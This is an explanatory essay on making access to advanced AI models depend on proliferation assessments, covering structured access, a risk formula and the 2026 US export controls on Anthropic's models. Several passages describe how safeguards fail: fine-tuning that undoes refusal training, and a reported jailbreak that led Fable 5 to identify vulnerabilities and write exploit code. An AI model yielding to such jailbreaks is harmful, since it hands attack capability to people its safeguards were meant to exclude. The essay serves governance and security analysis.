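# Making access to advanced AI models conditional on verified proliferation assessments

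## What it means to make access depend on a proliferation assessment

A proliferation assessment is a reasoned finding on how far a particular transfer would spread a dangerous capability to people, organisations or states that did not already have it. The practice comes from nuclear export law. Under the proposal for artificial intelligence, a developer or government would withhold access to a powerful model until someone had made such a finding about both the model and the recipient. The main worries are that models could help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons.

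Writers on AI sometimes use "proliferation" more narrowly. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines it as the rapid spread of advanced models through free access, leaks or theft. This leaves out customers who are given access and then misuse it, whom an access decision also has to cover. The definition also ties proliferation to the spread of the model, which doesn't always match the spread of dangerous capabilities. A user can get a working cyberattack from a model without access to its weights. And even if a million people copy a model, no dangerous capability spreads if all of them could already do what it does.

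### What a gatekeeper can withhold

The most important thing to withhold is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They come as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on without the developer's involvement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls the release of weights one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. In February 2023, Meta made researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA and bound them to terms of use. These conditions did very little to restrict access, since according to CFG, users had posted the file on several websites within a week.

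A developer can instead keep the weights and offer hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers and users send in requests. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Hosting lets people use the tool without handing over the information. The provider can also make users log in, monitor what they do and block those who break the rules.

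Releasing only part of the information is a poor substitute. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't generate any replies unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the chatbot.

A provider can also withhold particular capabilities of a model it hosts. Google's image-recognition service, another of Shevlane's examples, recognised only a set list of celebrities' faces, and Google limited who could use that feature. A language model provider can similarly refuse certain requests or deny most customers fine-tuning (further training on their own data), which can override a model's safety training even when the model never leaves the provider's servers. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include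 Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, describe how one developer might give a government safety institute the weights, trusted researchers fine-tuning and the public a chat window. In practice, therefore, developers more often decide which recipient gets which kind of access than whether to grant access at all.

"Safeguards" is an awkward word in this field, because it covers measures on the model and measures on the recipient. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, list what a hypothetical developer might put around a hosted model:

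- training the model to refuse harmful requests
- identity checks on users
- classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers
- account bans and reports to the police
- cash rewards for people who report ways round the defences
- daily repairs

Recipient safeguards include secure storage and a promise not to pass the model on. Nuclear lawyers usually use "safeguards" in this sense, to mean the controls that a receiving state keeps on its material.

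Nearly all the listed model safeguards depend on the provider's servers. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Leaving hazardous material out of the original training data seems to last better, though a user can still supply the missing information. An assessor who tests only the hosted product has therefore not tested the model that a recipient of the weights would have.

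### Who makes the finding, and how long it must hold

The developer is the obvious assessor because it knows the model best, but it also earns money by granting access. Kembery and Reed point out that a generous access policy can bring in paying customers while making malicious users more capable.

A third party would not have that interest, or would have it less obviously. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets a model early, partly so that outside auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

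Governments can draw on intelligence about recipients that no company has, but they may not disclose their reasoning. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects to the US government's 2026 arrangement for previewing new models because the threshold for which models it covers is classified, so outsiders cannot examine it.

The remaining candidate is an international body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in the nuclear field. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2024), US law makes the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards a condition of nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. The US government still writes its own assessment and makes its own decision. The work can be split in AI too. The developer can test the model, a government can vet the recipient, and an outsider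 can check both.

Some conditions, such as a test result or a background check, have to be met only once, before access begins, while others must continue to be met afterward. For example, the US nuclear statute, as published on GovInfo, requires the receiving state to guarantee safeguards for as long as the material remains under its control, whatever happens to the rest of the agreement.

Clymer and colleagues propose a condition for AI that continues to apply after launch. The developer keeps attacking its own safeguards and must repair them or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a set limit. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for the correction, a figure they admit is arbitrary. The condition continues because the facts behind the original finding change. Users discover new ways past safeguards, and developers change the product. Tse and colleagues want a new test after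 any material change to the training, the architecture, the tools a model can use or the way it is released.

The conditions a gatekeeper can enforce depend on whether it provides hosted access or the model's weights. If a recipient with hosted access fails a condition, the gatekeeper can end the access the same day. Once a recipient has the weights, a lasting condition is a promise, only as reliable as the law or inspections that back it. A finding that supports hosted access therefore has to hold until the next review, while one that supports releasing weights has to hold for as long as any copy exists.

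### The calculation behind the decision

An assessment informs a calculation, whether or not anyone writes it down:

**added risk = chance that the recipient misuses or passes on the access × (chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative) × harm**

In symbols, this is *q* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *H*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula, in which risk is the frequency of attempts times the probability that the whole chain of events succeeds times the damage.

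The first factor, *q*, concerns the recipient. It covers both bad intent and carelessness, because an honest laboratory with poor security can have a model stolen. If the recipient receives the model's weights, *q* must also cover everyone a copy might eventually reach.

The term in brackets is uplift, which is how much the model raises a user's chance of succeeding at the harmful task. Safeguards reduce *p₁*, but if the recipient gets the weights, *p₁* should be the value for the model after a competent team has removed its safeguards.

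The choice of *p₀* can determine the result, and researchers disagree about it. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Clymer and colleagues start from a world where the developer has not deployed the assistant in question. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compare an openly released model with older technology such as web search, or with closed models. Clymer and colleagues' baseline is the right one for a decision about access, because refusing access takes away only that model and leaves the attacker with everything else.

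Assessors have often skipped this comparison. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against a framework they had developed and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They point out, for example, that a language model's accurate account of a dangerous pathogen proves little if the same account is on the internet. They were judging the research of early 2024, which dealt with much weaker models than today's.

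*H* is the damage if the attempt succeeds, in dollars or in deaths.

In a hypothetical case, a security firm applies for hosted access to a model. The assessor estimates a 1% chance of misuse or leakage and $500 million in damage from a successful attack. An attacker would succeed 12% of the time with the model and 10% of the time with the best alternative. The expected added damage from granting access is therefore 0.01 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $100,000. If the attacker's chance with the best alternative were only 2%, the expected added damage would be $500,000. With that same 2%, it would be $10 million if the firm asked for the weights instead and the chance of misuse or leakage rose to 20%.

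Because the three factors are multiplied, a very low value for any one of them can be enough for approval. An applicant can be approved for being trustworthy or for requesting a model that adds nothing to the risk. Errors multiply too, so if each estimate could be three times too low, the product could be 27 times too low.

The formula also simplifies, by assuming that the model changes only the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) split cyber risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. It found uplift in seven of nine scenarios, and all four factors contributed. These are tentative estimates from a model and not counts of real attacks, but they suggest that something is missing. Let *q₀* be the chance that the recipient would attempt the harm without access and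 *q₁* the chance with it. For a fixed *H*, the added risk is then

(*q₁p₁* − *q₀p₀*) × *H* = [*q₁*(*p₁* − *p₀*) + (*q₁* − *q₀*)*p₀*] × *H*.

The second term inside the square brackets stands for attempts that would not have happened without the model. The short formula omits this term, so it understates the danger of a model that makes attacks easier to attempt but no more effective.

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. Subtracting *p₀* makes this easy to miss, because every release that an assessor approves may become the "best alternative" for the next, which raises *p₀* and makes each new difference look small.

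Refusing access to a model also means losing its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, since it has no way to weigh benefits against risk and leaves out what is lost by not releasing. Kembery and Reed describe those losses as slower safety research, useful applications that nobody builds, and more unequal power over AI. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, adds in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report, that investment and talent might move to more permissive countries. Some security is lost too, because defenders who cannot get the model find fewer of the holes in their own systems. The fact that access adds some risk is therefore not enough to justify refusing it.

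### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source is the US Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act added strict conditions for significant nuclear exports to the Atomic Energy Act. The amended law requires the State Department to supply a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement with each proposed cooperation agreement.

AI developers took up the problem much later, and at first no law governed it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), but withheld the full model for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), as updated that May, described a "staged release", in which OpenAI would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects after each. OpenAI justified publishing the second size with an informal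 version of the calculation above, saying that the risk of misuse was lower than for the full model and that many others could already train something similar.

Four outside research organisations studied the unreleased full model, and OpenAI said in August that their findings might change its plans. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI published the full weights in November, nine months after the announcement, having seen ["no strong evidence of misuse so far"](#).

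It is hard to learn much from that outcome, because the delay may have helped, or the model may never have been dangerous enough for the delay to matter.

Staged release also requires the developer to keep the model's weights secret until it chooses to release them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

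Shevlane's proposal of structured access, published the same year, shifted the discussion from what to publish to how people should interact with a model. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI made available only to approved users through a hosted service. He argued that limits on use achieve little unless the developer also stops users from modifying or reproducing the model. He accepted that governments or other bodies might make the decisions about access.

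Kembery and Reed proposed "responsible access policies" in 2024. A developer would test its model under each kind of access, assess the risk from each category of user, and commit in advance to when it would grant or revoke access. This is nearly a proliferation assessment, though they didn't call it one. They noted that OpenAI's safety framework at the time included restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted.

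Z.AI followed a similar sequence in 2026 with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In each of these cases, the developer set the condition and decided whether it had been met. It was no longer safe to assume that developers alone would make these decisions after 12 June 2026, when, according to RUSI, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

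## The 2026 controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Ten days before that order, on 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told federal agencies to design a voluntary procedure for examining powerful models before release. In April, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. Trump also abandoned a draft that gave the government 90 days of access to each model, and the version he signed allows up to 30.

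### What the order set up

The agencies had until 1 August to build a classified process for testing a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that joins can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

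The 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to those partners. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' early access must last, or require the model to pass any test before public release. As written, the order would let a developer learn that its model is covered, wait 30 days and release it as planned, regardless of what the government had found.

The order also gives no criteria for who can receive the model as a trusted partner, though it does provide for a test of the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this omission. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model would not be covered on the ground that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

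*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists three ways the review could miss something: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal computer systems would make those systems a target.

Section 3(c) of the order bars reading section 3 as authority to require licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other laws, so the order did not stop it from requiring a licence.

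### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against dangerous requests and Mythos 5 had fewer. Anyone who could get past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

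Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, a bypass known as a jailbreak. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. According to S&P Global, when a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a press report on Jassy's role, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it.

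On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. As quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. The requirement covered "deemed exports", the export-law term for giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the extension of export controls to models, and to access to them, unprecedented.

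Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not restrict. A provider has to know who its recipients are to end hosted access for only some of them.

Published accounts reveal little about the assessment behind the letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports Lutnick's fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But he gave no basis for thinking the restrictions necessary, according to News Times. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. Six days later, in Representative Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier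 Model Export Controls* (2026), members of the House asked for the factual basis and the technical evaluation. It remains unclear whether any government laboratory had tested the bypass before the first letter went out.

The two sides also disagree about what Amazon found. Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed none of those abilities. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and said that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. All eight models it tried, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

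In terms of the risk calculation, Anthropic was arguing that *p₀* was already as high as *p₁*, so the bypass gave an attacker no uplift. Its tests support that for the particular results in the report, but they can't show what else the same method might have drawn out of Fable 5. That mattered if officials believed the bypass gave access to everything the model could do. Outsiders can't easily settle this. Amazon told Fox Business that it does not share the details of its security discussions with governments.

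Anthropic's broader objection was that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a standard of recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if applied to every developer. That seems right if a single narrow bypass was the only reason for the letter.

Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly and had not taken seriously enough their request to fix the problem. In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official describes the controls as a "last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

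If the officials' account is accurate, they were partly assessing the developer. A developer's conduct matters to risk because a hosted model's safeguards depend on the company repairing them quickly. But the government had published no standard for judging a developer's cooperation, and the two sides disagree about what was said in the phone calls.

The decision to restrict Mythos 5 is harder to explain, because the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only selected partners had Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) suggests one possible reason. It says the government had expressed concern about Mythos partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. That would be a finding about a recipient, separate from the jailbreak. Semafor does not say that this concern led to the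 letter.

### How the government lifted the controls

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to Semafor, the company could now release the model to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. An annex to the letter listed them. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

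The calculation can justify restoring Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 would give a malicious user more help, so *p₁* is higher, but the chance of misuse, *q*, should be much lower among about 100 chosen institutions than among the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5.

That argument works only if someone has assessed the institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a controlled item reaches an unapproved user or is put to an unapproved use. Neither Axios nor Semafor reports any criteria for getting onto the list, and an organisation that Lutnick left out would not know what to correct. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

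Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not say what these would be. Axios could not establish how the company had resolved the original concerns.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He again cited a BIS evaluation of diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, though CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

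A high block rate against one known technique is evidence that the flaw was fixed, but only weak evidence that the safeguards will block new techniques, which Anthropic expects people to find.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI's view of the original safeguards seems at odds with the department's decision to restrict the model on 12 June.

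Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which DW describes from a Reuters report, listed three promises by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. In its own list, Anthropic also offers government evaluators early access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with them, and computing power for government testing. None of the reported promises includes a number or test result that would let an outsider tell whether Anthropic had kept it.

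When the government dropped the licence requirement, it gave up its formal veto over who received Mythos 5 but kept a say in the choice. The company said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government about which other domestic and foreign partners would get the model.

The episode lasted eighteen days. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, senators complained that the department and the company had negotiated the outcome "outside of public view".

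There was no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts, as Anthropic acknowledged. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has since begun to draft one. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for
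- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique

The first criterion amounts to uplift. Applied to the June dispute, it would rightly focus the debate on whether the bypass gave users anything that other models did not. However, the scale was proposed after the restriction by the company whose model the government had restricted, and the bypass would score low by that company's own account. The scale also does not assess recipients.

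### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source cited security concerns but described no particular finding about the model. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

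OpenAI complied on 26 June, the same day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5. OpenAI had shown officials its model's capabilities beforehand. Its statement describes a limited preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is weaker than Axios' "government-approved". The published accounts don't make clear whether OpenAI chose the partners and told officials, or officials made the final decision.

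OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and people who defend computer systems. The company said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to wider release within weeks. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

By 8 July the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), relying on one source, reports that CAISI had done additional testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. This assessment is better documented than the one of 12 June, since it is at least known who tested the model before the decision. Axios does not say what the tests were, what they found or what score was required, and it mentions no new promises by OpenAI.

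CAISI's role also differs from the one set out in the executive order, under which the NSA director decides which models are covered. OpenAI pointed out at the time that the order's framework did not exist yet, and the government made all its June and July decisions about both companies before that procedure was ready.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official gave no details of its contents. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

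The order does not require this secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which presumably covers things like how to apply, how long each stage lasts and how officials choose trusted partners. The benchmarking process has an obvious reason to be secret, since a published cyber test could help attackers or let developers train their models to the test. But the government could publish the framework's rules on such matters without revealing any test questions.

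Keeping the review rules secret also affects competition. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that by September a coalition from both left and right was asking for the rules to be published. Stan writes that only the big companies had read them, and that developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. A small developer that does not know the procedure cannot prepare for it before releasing weights, which is irreversible.

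The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare. The unknowns Conner lists include which models the framework covers, who has access to the text and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore cannot work out for themselves whether it covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, or any later model.

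When officials met six leading companies on 3 December, the deadlines they announced were for the White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement on companies' internal controls and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines and does not mention publication of the framework.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He calls this the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, although Congress never explicitly authorised one. He sees the controls on Anthropic as a standing threat to any company that might decline a "voluntary"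 request, and is certain that OpenAI took note of them two weeks later.

Conner's main fear is favouritism. Without public criteria, an administration could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's go ahead. Conner presents these as hypotheticals, but the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply chain risk, barring defence contractors from using its technology. The concern isn't confined to the president's usual opponents. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who said the trusted-partner provision could open the door to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

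The administration replies that the framework is voluntary. The order explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing, officials repeated the point when they announced the framework in August, and OpenAI itself described its June preview as voluntary. In the administration's account, the controls on Anthropic were an emergency measure against one company that would not cooperate. A Commerce Department spokesman pointed to how quickly the government had resolved the matter.

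This disagreement is partly about words. The 12 June letter imposed a literal licence requirement, not a de facto one, but only for two models and foreign recipients. The executive order by itself imposes no such requirement. The main dispute is over GPT-5.6, because OpenAI held back a launch until officials approved, even though no legal order existed.

Conner's argument is stronger in that case, though his evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said that the company had planned open access. OpenAI gave up the launch it wanted and waited for approval, as if it needed permission. It could also have been seeking goodwill in Washington or acting out of concern about the model. The best evidence for the administration's position would be a developer that declined a request and faced no consequences. But in June, when officials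 believed that Anthropic was resisting them, they imposed export controls the same day.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic took much the same position on 12 June, as it was shutting its models down. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

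## The legal power to impose the condition

No US statute requires developers to get government approval before releasing an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department relied instead on export law, which lets it require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or know-how to foreigners. The strength of the department's legal claim depends on what the recipient would get. It has a good claim to control the transfer of model weights and an arguable claim to control some dangerous outputs. Its claim over hosted access is the weakest, though most users lost this kind of access in June.

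### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, define an export first as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the June letter also covered transfers between foreign countries, transfers within a foreign country, and release of the models to a foreign person inside the United States.

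The deemed-export rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treats any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a visiting French colleague, that counts as an export to France. U.S. permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

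Weights fit these definitions well because they are a file that one party sends and another possesses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers them the easiest part of a model to control under export law. But if a model stays on the developer's servers, a control on its weights affects almost nobody except foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein adds that these employees may include the researchers needed to fix whatever worries the government.

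The export control list has no entry for weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added one, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), rescinded it in a rule released in November 2026. To impose the condition, BIS would therefore need a new listing or a letter to the company. It would also have to act before the developer posts the weights for anyone to download and share, because the regulations exclude published material, which probably includes weights posted that way.

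Hosted access is harder to call an export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains that the rules assume one party hands an identifiable item to another, whereas people can call a hosted model from anywhere at any time. The user receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's analysis, republished by Mondaq, notes that companies have widely relied on those opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

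The department would probably argue that enough access amounts to a transfer of the model, because of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copycat model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working backward from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to source code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled person can do this, so the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a single prompt a deemed export either. The distillation argument seems to support a limit on mass querying better than a ban on every foreign user.

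According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could also plausibly have relied on an exception for published software if its model was widely available. Fable 5 poses a problem for the government either way. If using the service amounts to receiving the software, Anthropic had arguably published it by offering it to the general public, and if using the service doesn't, Anthropic hadn't exported it. But it is far from certain that the exception applies, because published material must be free of restrictions on passing it on, and nobody could pass on Fable 5 at all. The argument is also weak for Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners.

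Model outputs avoid much of this difficulty because they leave the server and reach the user. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law covers controlled information whether a person or a model produced it. It describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about weapons and other defence articles, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled military data under the separate rules for arms exports. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the result is stronger evidence of a legal problem than of a practical danger.

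Just Security treats the developer of a hosted model as the exporter, because the developer decides who can use it and which requests it will refuse. Civil liability doesn't depend on intent, so a developer couldn't escape it just because a user had tricked the model. Answers that repeat published information would usually be exempt, but a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published.

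A licence requirement for outputs would be very hard to comply with. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. A cautious developer would block whole subjects or whole groups of users.

### The two grounds in the June letter

The first ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

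House members raised a procedural objection in their 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, asking whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as emerging technology. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. The word "interim" gives him some support, since a control that had to wait for a full process would be useless in an emergency. But the process offers no protection if the department can skip it whenever it calls a control interim.

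The other objection is that the department never said what made the models "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as a commodity or software. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify that other item. It was also the first time the department had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

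The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS does this in an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without a public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly under its weapons-related powers, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific parties in China.

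Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement. A concern about users in a few countries became a restriction on all foreign recipients, including Canadian programmers. There is no sign that anyone had estimated how likely these recipients were to misuse the models or pass them on, which is a serious gap for a proliferation assessment.

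The government's best case combines hosted access with outputs. A model like Fable 5 might produce code for attacking computer systems, and that code may itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop or use hacking tools that export law already covers. Rozenshtein argues that the department could then defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers. A worldwide ban would also make some practical sense, because an intelligence officer can open an account through a company in a friendly country and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. If the danger was real, a public rulemaking would have taken too long.

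This is a respectable argument for a short emergency restriction, but it is too weak to support permanent licensing of hosted models. It depends on the disputed claim that the safeguards had failed badly. It also differs from the argument in the letter, which restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone build.

### The lawsuit and the pending bills

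Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, challenged the letter in court on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and that the company called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers under the statute.

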